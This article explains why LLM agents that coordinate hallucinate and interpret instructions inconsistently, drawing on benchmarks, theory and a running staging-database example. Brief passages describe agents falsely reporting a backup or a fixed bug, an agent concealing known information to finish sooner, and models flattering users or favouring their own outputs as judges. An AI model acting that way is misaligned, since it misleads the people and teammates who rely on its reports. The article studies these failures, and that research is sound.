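# Hallucination and semantic inconsistency in AI agents that must coordinate

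## What are hallucination, semantic inconsistency and shared meaning?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more text. Developers run LLMs as agents that carry out tasks, and often run several together to divide a job. These agents coordinate mostly by sending each other messages in ordinary language. This works only if a message is true enough to act on and the receiving agent understands it as the sender meant it. An agent hallucinates when it confidently states something false or unsupported, so its teammates can't safely act on what it says. Semantic inconsistency means that the same instruction leads to different actions at different times or in different agents, so the sender can't rely on being understood as intended.

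### Agents, teams and a small example

An LLM agent is an LLM that runs in a loop. *Aegis* (2025), a study of how agents fail in their environments, describes a typical run. The agent starts with a task and a system prompt of standing rules. At each step, it may reason in text and call a tool, such as a database query, and the environment returns a response. The ordinary software around the model, called the harness, builds the text the model reads, runs the tool calls and decides which of them take effect.

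*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey by Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), describes the same loop more formally. The agent never sees the whole environment, so it works from a belief state, its running picture of the situation. "Belief" here need only mean what the agent's text and actions imply about the world. The agent uses its belief state and goal to form a plan, turns the plan into an action, receives an observation, writes to its memory and updates the belief state. A multi-agent system runs several of these loops side by side and adds one step in which agents broadcast messages to their neighbours and another in which the pattern of who talks to whom can change.

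Suppose a company keeps a staging system, a test copy of its live service, and tells two agents to "clean up the staging data". The database agent can read and change the tables. The storage agent manages files and backups and sets up the nightly tests. The company wants those tests to run on data free of junk. It would accept either emptying the tables, which the tests can refill from a template, or repairing the existing rows, but it wants a backup first in both cases. Neither agent can see what the other sees.

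### Hallucination

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), machine translation researchers first used the word for translations unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any passage that the source document does not support, and many researchers now use it for false statements about the world in general.

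That leaves two standards. An output is faithful if it agrees with what the model was given, and factual if it agrees with the world. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when a user asks where Holmes lives, answers that he is fictional and has no real address, which is factual but unfaithful. An output can also be faithful but wrong, as when the database agent works from a list of twelve tables and reports twelve after someone has added a thirteenth. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, does not count an answer as a hallucination if it is wrong only because the world has since changed. The choice of standard also determines what a checker needs. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the view that judging factuality requires an outside authority, whereas one can judge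 hallucination against the evidence the model was supposed to use.

Liu and colleagues try to cover all this with one definition. An evaluator chooses a reference world (a document, a database, the state of a web page), the part of it that the model can see, and a policy for conflicts, such as "the document overrides outside knowledge". These choices determine whether each claim c in an output for input x is true, false or unknown, written T(x, c). An output contains a hallucination if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one of its observable claims. The Holmes answer is therefore a hallucination if the passage overrides outside knowledge, but not if outside knowledge overrides the passage.

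For teamwork this is a little too lenient. Say the storage agent writes "backup finished" without having looked, and the backup did in fact finish. The claim is true, so by the formula nothing has gone wrong. In the older summarisation sense it is a hallucination, because unsupported text counts even when it happens to be right, and the older sense suits a teammate who is about to delete data on the strength of that message. So the useful definition is the wider one: a hallucination is a fluent statement that is false, or that the model's inputs and observations do not support, and that the model presents as fact. A supported claim has an observation or a source behind it. An agent that writes "I don't know whether the backup finished", or asks, abstains, and abstention is not hallucination. (It doesn't finish the job either, as Liu and colleagues note.)

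Agents can hallucinate in what they do as well as in what they write. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user tells an agent to click the "Submit" button on a payment page whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", and the agent issues a click on the nonexistent button. *HEAL* (2025) studies household agents that plan with objects absent from the scene they have observed. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) collects such cases from existing agent tests and sorts them by whether the action is unfaithful to the task instructions, the history of the run, or the current observations. In one case, an agent had to tell two users about their invalid passwords. Its click to open a chat with Mark Johnson failed, and the screen still showed the chat with Mike Chen, but the agent proceeded as if the switch had worked and sent Mark's password information to Mike. In another,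 an agent asking a colleague for approval to delete some repositories was asked a question its brief didn't cover and answered "1-2 weeks", an estimate with no basis in anything it had read.

Lin and colleagues' taxonomy follows the stages of the loop instead. The staging task supplies an illustration of each type.

| Type | What goes wrong | In the staging task |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | A plausible plan is illogical or unsupported | The plan relies on a snapshot that no one has made |
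| Execution | The agent claims a step that never happened, or invents a tool or its settings | The agent reports a backup that never ran |
| Perception | The agent's observation departs from the real environment | The agent takes an error page for a success notice |
| Memorization | The agent relies on outdated, invented or mixed-up memories | The agent works from last month's list of tables |
| Communication | Agents exchange inaccurate, misleading or fabricated information | The false backup report reaches the database agent |

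The communication type matters most for teams, and it is also the most loosely defined. Lin and colleagues list false messages among its causes, along with poor timing, ambiguous wording, mismatched formats and outdated routing, so agents that "talk past each other" count as hallucinating even if every message is true. It seems better to separate false messages from the other causes, because comparing a true but ambiguous message with the logs would not reveal a problem.

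Zhang and colleagues treat hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong actions, since an agent may also fail because it doesn't know an interface or plans badly. Liu and colleagues define hallucination more narrowly. If an agent understands its situation correctly, they classify a poor plan as a planning error and ignoring the goal as an instruction-following error. Zhang and colleagues would count some of these instruction-following errors as hallucinations. The narrower definition is more helpful for coordination, because a teammate that misreports needs different checks from one that disobeys.

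In the running example, the storage agent's backup call fails, but the agent reports "backup finished". The database agent interprets the message correctly and empties the tables, leaving the company with no data and no backup. *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark that sorts hallucinations like this into perception, memory, causality and uncertainty, found many of them unsolved even for frontier models.

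### Semantic inconsistency

Semantic inconsistency means different answers, actions or interpretations for inputs with the same meaning. It can occur within one model, when rerunning or rewording a request changes what the model does, or between two agents, when they interpret the same message differently.

The levels are connected, even when both agents run on the same model. Let p be the chance that the model reads "clean up" as "empty the tables", and 1 − p the chance that it reads it as "repair the rows". If the two agents settle on a reading independently, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². At p = 0.9 that comes to 0.82. A model that departs from its usual reading one time in ten thus gives a pair of agents that clash nearly one time in five. (The independence is an assumption. Agents that share a prompt or talk first may do better.)

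When they do clash, the database agent empties the tables while the storage agent, expecting repaired rows, switches off the refill from the template. The nightly tests then run on empty tables, even though no one has said anything false and the backup is fine.

Consistency and correctness are separate properties, and all four combinations occur:

| | Every answer is acceptable | At least one answer is wrong |
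|---|---|---|
| **The agents agree** | Both report that the backup failed, and it did | Both report that the backup succeeded, and it failed |
| **The agents differ** | One would empty the tables and the other repair the rows; the company would accept either | One counts 12 duplicate rows and the other 40; there are 12 |

When a question has only one right answer, two conflicting answers show that at least one is wrong. The bottom-left cell therefore applies only where several answers would be acceptable, as with names, plans and loosely worded orders, which make up much of what teammates send each other. In either case, agents can agree on an answer that is false.

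### What shared meaning requires

A sender and receiver have shared meaning when they take a message to refer to the same things and to call for the same action. Two agents that agree on what "clean up" means can still clean different things if one takes "the staging data" to mean only the tables and the other includes the uploaded test files.

People handle this with common ground: what the parties to a conversation know, and know that they all know. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe how speakers add to it. One person presents an utterance, and the contribution is complete only when the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. In a recorded exchange Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer no. Until that point, Clark and Brennan argue, Alan had uttered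 a question but had not succeeded in asking it. The standard the two aim for is a mutual belief that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes, and so it rises with the stakes. To pin down a reference, listeners offer an alternative description ("Joe Wright you mean?"); to pin down a telephone number, they repeat it digit by digit. (AI researchers often call a claim "grounded" when it has evidence behind it, which is a different idea.)

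By these standards, "Understood, proceeding" is weak evidence that an agent has understood. "I will empty the tables and leave the uploaded files alone" is much better evidence, because the other party could spot a misreading. The medium also matters. Of the eight features that Clark and Brennan use to compare media, email has only two: the reader can review a message, and the writer can revise it before sending. It lacks shared surroundings, visible attention and precise timing. Text messages between agents resemble email in this respect, and each check on understanding takes another turn.

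Each party also has to estimate the common ground. In Clark and Schaefer's *Contributing to Discourse*, every participant has a private set of assumptions about what everyone takes for granted. These sets vary from person to person, "though usually not too drastically", a claim based on human conversation.

A convention saves some of this work. The standard account comes from the philosopher David Lewis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) explains it with two people who want to dine together and don't care whether they meet at Luigi's or Fabio's. Either restaurant works as long as both people choose it. For Lewis, a convention is a regularity in how a group behaves in a recurring situation of this kind. Everyone conforms, expects the others to conform and wants to conform given that they do; some other regularity would also have worked; and all of this is common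 knowledge. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's account, with the work that followed it, as arguably still the received view, and extends the idea to coordination between a person's past and future selves. An AI agent that leaves notes for its later runs faces much the same coordination problem.

Signals between agents are conventional in this sense. The storage agent might mark a table "clean" to mean "backed up and ready to empty", while the database agent uses the same mark to mean "already repaired". Either meaning would work if both agents adopted it. Philosophers dispute nearly every clause of Lewis's definition, including common knowledge, and Tyler Burge objected that people can follow a convention without realising that any alternative exists. On his view, we can speak of conventions among LLM agents without assuming that they have layers of knowledge about each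 other's knowledge. A convention in this weaker sense is an arbitrary link between a signal and a meaning that works only because all parties use it.

### Why communication matters when views are partial

The agents need to talk because each sees only part of the situation, a condition called partial observability. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first published in 2000) studies how hard planning becomes for teams whose members share one reward but receive separate observations. Each member follows a policy, a rule that maps its observations so far to its next action. The problem is to decide whether some combination of policies earns at least a given total reward within a given number of steps.

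For a single agent with a partial view, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. With two or more agents, it becomes NEXP-complete. No algorithm can then solve every case in polynomial time, and the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time (exponential in an exponential of the problem's size).

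The proof illustrates why. It uses a huge floor and a set of tiles, with rules about which tiles may lie side by side. The environment picks two positions and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its own position without knowing the other's, and the team receives a penalty if the two tiles could not both appear in those positions on a legal floor. The agents can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if they have agreed on an entire legal floor beforehand. If they could tell each other their positions, they would need only two tiles that fit.

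Pynadath and Tambe's *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) proves the general version of that last point. If sending messages carries no penalty and messages can convey everything an agent observes, then sharing everything is at least as good as any other policy, including silence and lying. The team's problem then becomes that of a single planner who sees everything the agents see, and its complexity drops back to PSPACE-complete. If sending messages does carry a penalty, the worst case is as hard as before, which Goldman and Zilberstein's *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) also found.

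These theorems concern exact optimal plans in the worst case. LLM agents don't compute optimal plans, so the theorems don't show how often they fail. The theorems' assumptions are more instructive, because hallucination and semantic inconsistency break them. In Pynadath and Tambe's proof, the message that arrives under full sharing is the sender's observation, which is not true of a hallucinated report. Goldman and Zilberstein state that their agents "share the same language of communication", and leave the growth of mutual understanding to separate work. Agents that interpret messages inconsistently no longer share one language. With either fault, pooling messages does not give the team the view of a single planner, no matter how much its members communicate.

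Lack of information is a different problem from hallucination or semantic inconsistency. Suppose the backup succeeded and both agents take "clean up" to mean emptying the tables. The storage agent has a note in its files that the sales team needs one of the tables for a customer demonstration on Friday, but it doesn't mention this and the database agent doesn't ask. The database agent empties the table, and the demonstration fails. Every message was true and both agents understood it the same way, but one more message would have prevented the damage.

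The line between missing information and hallucination is not sharp. *ACCORD* (2026) describes an agent that had to delete a payment card across several applications, deleted it in one and assumed that no other application stored one. It calls any such change, made before the agent has gathered the information it needs, "effectively a hallucination". That stretches the term, because agents in a team always lack some information when they act. A workable test is whether the agent asserts something it has not checked. An agent that empties the table without knowing about the note lacks information, while one that writes "no one is using these tables" without having checked is hallucinating. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) applies a similar test to household robots, sorting each object in a message by whether both agents,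 only the sender, only the receiver or neither has seen it. If neither has seen the object, the sender has either predicted it or made it up.

### Deception is something else

None of these faults requires an intention to mislead. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) adapts a definition from psychology, under which an LLM deceives when it deliberately conceals or fabricates information to create or maintain a belief that it considers false. Two agents that interpret "clean up" differently have neither the intention nor the contrary belief that this definition requires. An agent that never opened the note has nothing to conceal, but one that read it and kept quiet to finish sooner would be deceiving by this definition.

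*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) instead places hallucination within a broad category of behavioural deception, defined without reference to goals, and reserves "strategic" for deception that is goal-directed. This grouping fits the receiver's position, because a database agent that relies on a false "backup finished" message loses the same data whether the storage agent was mistaken or had seen the backup fail. The distinction still matters for finding the cause, and *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) makes it measurable on simple factual questions. It defines the probability of hallucination as 1 − P(truth) when the model simply answers, and the probability of lying as 1 − P(truth | lying intent) on questions whose answers the model knows, where the intent comes from an instruction or an incentive to mislead. If the false backup reports stop once the storage agent no longer gains by finishing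 early, that is evidence that it was lying. If they continue, the agent is more likely mistaken about the backup.

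## Why do current models still hallucinate, and how often?

An agent may falsely report that a backup is finished even when it has nothing to gain by doing so. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that such errors have two causes. Training a model to imitate text produces some false statements even if every sentence in the text is true, and most of the tests developers use to compare models then reward guessing over admitting ignorance. In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

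### How pretraining produces errors

Pretraining, the first stage of training, produces a base model that assigns a probability to every possible piece of text. Pretraining pushes these probabilities towards the frequencies in the training text.

Kalai and colleagues compare writing statements with what should be an easier job, judging whether a given statement is valid. They divide all plausible statements into a valid set V and a set of errors E, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. Any base model can then double as a judge: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They imagine testing this judge on a mixture, half of it valid statements from the training distribution and half random errors. If err is the probability that the base model writes an error, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the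 share of the mixture that the judge gets wrong, then

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. The term δ measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the total the training distribution gives them. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if the gap were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would bring the model closer to the training text. With both terms small, the bound is roughly err ≥ 2 · err_iiv, so a base model that can't tell true statements from false ones will also write false ones.

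Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a birthday it has never seen. But it has learned to write sentences giving birthdays about as often as people do, and each one needs a date. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this leads to hallucination using an idea from Alan Turing. The share of a sample made up of things seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next thing will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. They also prove that some calibrated model gets close to this rate, so the lower limit could not be raised much.

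Other errors come from weaknesses that a better model can overcome. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Models read text in chunks (here D/EEP/SEE/K), which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and found the one D. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text, which contains many errors.

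### Why models guess instead of abstaining

In a second stage, post-training, developers try to turn the base model into a useful assistant that doesn't state falsehoods with confidence. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the hallucination that remains after this stage to the way popular benchmarks are scored. Of the ten they examined, nine give credit only for correct answers, so "I don't know" earns nothing. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

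Suppose a model has a guess that is 20% likely to be right. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses none, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and abstaining earns 0, so even a wild guess is worth making. If an error loses 3 points, guessing earns 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points on average, so the model does better to abstain.

In general, if an error costs t/(1 − t) points, a guess beats abstention exactly when its chance of being right is above t. A penalty of 3 corresponds to a threshold of 75%. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for that threshold, but their formula gives 3.)

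| Chance that the guess is right | Errors cost 0 | Errors cost 1 | Errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 |
| 60% | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| 90% | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.6 |

The way a benchmark scores wrong answers can greatly affect a leaderboard. Two models might each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model that abstains on the other 30 scores 70, while one that guesses and gets 6 of them right scores 76. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the guessing model scores 4 and the abstaining model still scores 70.

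Kalai and colleagues want the established benchmarks to state such a threshold in their instructions. They call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers when its confidence is above the stated threshold and abstains otherwise. They doubt that extra hallucination tests would be enough, because a model that abstained would still score worse on all the other benchmarks. One of the nine benchmarks is SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's software patch passes a set of tests. An agent that says it couldn't fix the bug gets the same score as one that submits a broken patch and says the bug is fixed.

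### What the argument leaves open

The theorem applies only to calibrated base models, so it doesn't show that hallucination is unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that avoids it by answering a fixed set of questions from a database, doing sums with a calculator and otherwise saying "I don't know". Such a system models human writing poorly (its δ is large), but that wouldn't matter to people using it for facts. Post-training can move a model in that direction. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions showed good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. Developers can therefore train a model to abstain, but it will also withhold some guesses that would have been right.

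The second part of the argument, about incentives, proves that guessing is the best strategy under all-or-nothing scoring, but it doesn't measure how much of any real model's hallucination comes from that scoring. Measuring that would require training similar models under different scoring rules and comparing them.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework of Kalai and Vempala had no notion of truth. It counted anything the source documents might contain as a fact, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinated whenever it stated something absent from Wikipedia. The 2025 paper avoids this problem by assuming that all the training text is valid.

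The 20% figure is less relevant to agents than it looks. An agent can look up whether last night's backup finished, so the model doesn't have to memorise it as an arbitrary fact. The scoring argument still applies, because, as Kalai and colleagues note, a test that gives no credit for abstaining rewards a model for guessing even when it has searched and found nothing conclusive. However, their framework leaves out errors of interpretation. If a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobiles, the error can't be detected from the prompt and answer alone. Semantic inconsistency therefore needs a separate explanation.

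### How often models answer wrongly from memory

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark by Declan Jackson and colleagues at the testing company Artificial Analysis, does penalise wrong guesses. It tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version launched in October 2026, gives three figures for each model:

- Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions.
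- The hallucination rate is incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted).
- The net score is in effect the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. This amounts to a penalty of 1, under which a guess pays off if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because its denominator excludes correct answers. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 380. Its hallucination rate is 20/400, or 5%, although only 2% of all its replies are wrong.

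Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at about 4%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) describes the model as hallucinating "at 4.2% on factual questions", but the 4.2% is a share of only the questions it did not answer correctly. Voss also reports that the model answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, so it gave wrong answers to at most about 2.3% of all the questions (4.2% of the remaining 55%).

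The same distinction works the other way for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It leads on accuracy (79%) and net score (67), so about 12% of its replies must be wrong. But the hallucination rate is the share of errors among only the 21% of questions it didn't answer correctly, which makes its rate about 57%. The table lists these estimates beside those for the invented model from the example. It also shows errors as a share of the answers the model actually gave, which matters to a teammate.

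| Wrong answers as a share of | Invented model | Claude Fable 5.2 (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions not answered correctly | 5% | 57% |
| All questions | 2% | 12% |
| Answers given, ignoring partial ones | 3% | 13% |

On questions they can't answer correctly, Gemini 4 Carbon almost always abstains or gives a partial answer, while Claude Fable 5.2 gives a wrong answer more often than not. Fable can still have the best net score because it answers many other questions correctly. A low hallucination rate alone doesn't show that a model is useful. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model by current standards, has the third-lowest rate, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

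Models have improved quickly on this test. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the launch announcement, reported that all but three models were then more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. On a later Artificial Analysis leaderboard, before the question set changed, the best accuracy was 57% and the lowest hallucination rate was 17%. On version 1.1, the best accuracy is 79%. The two versions' figures are not strictly comparable, but the change of questions can't explain the increase, because the new version dropped questions that had become too easy and most models score lower on it.

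### How often models go beyond their sources

Agents write more than short answers, and they can often search. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in three-turn conversations. Each conversation opened with one of 950 questions, written or collected for the test, on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines or programming. A second LLM played the user and asked two follow-up questions. The model under test had to cite a source for its factual claims.

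For the first three subjects, the hallucination rate is the share of claims that are hallucinated, among those the judge extracted and could verify. A claim counts as hallucinated if the cited source can't be found or doesn't support it, so a true claim with the wrong source counts against the model. For programming, the rate is the share of whole responses that contain at least one invented package, import or function call. The headline figure, which averages the four subjects, therefore measures something different from the AA-Omniscience rate.

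| Average hallucination rate | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8% | 38.2% |

These models date from late 2025, and their makers have since replaced them, so their hallucination rates probably overstate the problem in the newest models. Within each family that Fan and colleagues tested, the more capable models hallucinated less. The pattern of errors is more likely to last. On research questions, search cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share with content that the cited source didn't support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. One reason is that many papers exist mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results. One claim cited a real paper on the SimpleQA benchmark but described its questions as time-sensitive, although that paper requires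 answers that don't change over time, and a teammate that checked only whether the paper existed would have accepted the claim.

Search sometimes raised the hallucination rate, from 33.5% to 35.6% for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and from 25.7% to 29.0% for Opus 4.5 on programming. More reasoning also had mixed effects. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with a lot. Fan and colleagues suggest that models that reason more also write longer answers with more claims, which gives them more chances to be wrong.

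Errors also persisted within a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first turn came back in later turns. The hallucination rate tended to rise over the conversation on subjects that required citations, but it fell in programming, apparently because the follow-up questions became narrower. An LLM judged all these claims. In a check on about 120 of them, it agreed with people 97% of the time on whether the reference was right and 87.9% on whether the source supported the claim, so small differences in how often sources failed to support claims don't mean much.

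Fan and colleagues separately tested abstention with 350 short questions about obscure or invented things. The models were fairly good at declining questions about artworks and papers that didn't exist, but guessed more often about real, little-known ones. A possible reason is that the training data contains just enough about obscure works to prompt a guess, and nothing about invented ones. Reasoning made GPT-5.2 abstain more but DeepSeek's models abstain less.

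### Which weaknesses have faded

Findings about hallucination go out of date quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited claims about LLMs on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each claim, they fitted a trend to estimate how much of the original effect remained by the end of that period, and called the claim expired if a fifth or less remained. They found that 22 claims had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had grown stronger.

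Some claims about hallucination are out of date, including the claim that models often invent references. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the citations in literature reviews by ChatGPT were fake. Given the same prompts, the recent models GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented citations, although some other models still did. Models also hallucinated less in specialised subjects and invented fewer software packages, but both problems remained.

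In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. This doesn't contradict Queen and Zou, since writers in 2025 used older models, and not always the best ones. But the fake citations already in print remain, so an agent that searches the literature today can find an invented reference in a real paper and pass it on, citing the real paper as its source.

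The results on flattery are more mixed. Models' tendency to praise work more when they know the user likes it is one of the three effects that grew stronger. But six of the eleven claims about flattery and deception no longer held, including the claim that models abandon correct answers when challenged, so these results don't show that models have become more flattering in general. The stronger effect could still matter in a team, where an agent reviewing a colleague's plan may approve it because the colleague clearly favours it. Models acting as judges also showed a stronger preference for their own output, which is a problem if one copy of a model checks another.

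### What a receiving agent cannot see

Suppose the storage agent's evidence makes it 60% likely that the backup finished. If a wrong answer loses no points, or only 1, its best move is to write "backup finished". The database agent needs much more certainty before it empties the tables. If losing the data would be 99 times as bad as finishing the clean-up would be good, it should go ahead only if the backup is more than 99% likely to exist. Training shaped the storage agent's threshold for making the claim, but the right threshold for acting on it depends on what the database agent is about to do.

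When the database agent asks a question, it could state the confidence threshold an answer must meet, much as Kalai and colleagues propose for tests, though they leave open whether existing models would respect it. Otherwise, the reply usually states a claim without the sender's uncertainty. The wording is a poor guide to that uncertainty because bluffs are often specific, such as "September 30" when an honest answer would be "sometime in autumn". Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal activity contains signals about whether its answer is right, but a teammate receives only the text. Asking the same question repeatedly can reveal guessing, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday. Detection methods such as semantic entropy build on the same idea, but an agent that receives a single message has no other answers to compare it with.

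## How consistent is one model with itself?

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for one person when it was given the same request three times. An agent's interpretation of an instruction can also change between runs. If the company tells the database agent to "clean up the staging data" every night, the agent may empty the tables on most nights and repair the rows on others. This variation can come from the random choice of words, small numerical differences on the server, the wording of the instruction, or the other text the model reads along with it.

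### Where the variation comes from

An LLM writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It computes a score for every token it could write next, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how random the pick is. If token i has score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

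Suppose that at T = 1 the database agent starts its plan with "empty" 90% of the time and "repair" 10% of the time, odds of 9 to 1. Halving the temperature to T = 0.5 squares the odds to 81 to 1, so "repair" comes up only about 1.2% of the time. At T = 0 the software always picks the highest-scoring token. The first word can matter a great deal because the model generates each new word based on the text so far, so the rest of the plan usually follows from how it began.

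Even temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same output every time. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The scores an agent's model gives to possible next tokens may depend very slightly on how busy the server is. This rarely matters, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, it can change which one the model picks, and the outputs diverge from there.

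Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, list rounding, hardware, and changes in tool and user responses among the reasons that agents vary under deterministic settings. They ran small Qwen models eight times on each task at temperature zero. Before extra training, the standard deviation of the models' progress scores ranged from 38% to 132% of the mean. Different replies from users and tools may explain much of this variation, so the scores don't measure the effect of rounding alone.

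The other two causes change the model's input. "Clean up the staging data" and "tidy the staging data" contain different tokens and so produce different scores. Training tends to make the answers similar but doesn't guarantee that they match. The same instruction can also produce different scores when it follows a page of backup logs than when it follows a list of tables. The text before an instruction almost always differs between agents in a team, because each agent has its own tools and history.

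### Simple questions, repeated

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models get easy questions right every time. The benchmark, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. To pass a family, a model must answer all four prompts correctly on each of four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

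The top five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but on average they passed only 85.8% of the families. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% of families passed. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of families, and the weakest model passed 18.6%. The top five could all solve every family at least once, so they failed some families because they were inconsistent rather than incapable.

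The drop is smaller than independent errors would produce. If each of Astra's answers had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, Astra would get all 16 right in only 0.978^16 = 70% of families. Astra must therefore fail repeatedly on a small number of families and make almost no errors on the rest.

The exam overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong in four attempts. The exam also does not show that people are more consistent than models. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the top models' single-attempt scores, and a fair comparison of consistency would need the same people to answer each question 16 times.

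Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), and 79 of the 136 question families include pictures. Misjudged positions, directions and paths accounted for 31% of wrong answers, and miscounted objects for another 23%. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual problems than with text problems. Agents that only exchange text should therefore do better than the headline figure suggests, while agents that work from screenshots may not.

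### When the wording changes

The variants in *Humanity's First Exam* change objects and layout as well as wording, and the repeated attempts add random sampling. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of wording. They took questions from two factual benchmarks (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two mathematical ones (GSM8K and MATH-500), and had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase each one several times. They discarded paraphrases that shared too many words with the original, then ran two automatic checks for changes in meaning. All 13 models ran with deterministic decoding, so random sampling can't explain differences in a model's answers.

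Average accuracy barely moved, usually by less than five percentage points. But the averages hide many changes on individual questions, as the results for GPT-4.1 show:

| GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original wording | 38% | 76% | 94% | 94% |
| Correct by majority across wordings | 38% | 75% | 94% | 91% |
| Questions with conflicting results across wordings | 30% | 21% | 15% | 8% |

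On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1's result on the original wording differed from its majority result for 14% of the questions. The two accuracy figures were still almost the same, because rewording turned about as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. The company could not tell from a benchmark average that its agent handles "clean up" correctly and "tidy" incorrectly.

Small Qwen 3 models had the highest rate of conflict, about 47%. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were more consistent, though neither size nor reasoning eliminated conflicts. The study's newest models were GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, so current models probably conflict less often.

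The measure can undercount or overcount inconsistency. For the factual questions, Faghih and colleagues graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and counted a conflict when different wordings of a question received different grades. Two different wrong answers therefore count as consistent, while a wrong answer and an "I don't know" count as a conflict. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning slightly. When people checked about 1,250 pairs, agreement ranged from 92% to 98%, and a stricter check did not change the conclusions.

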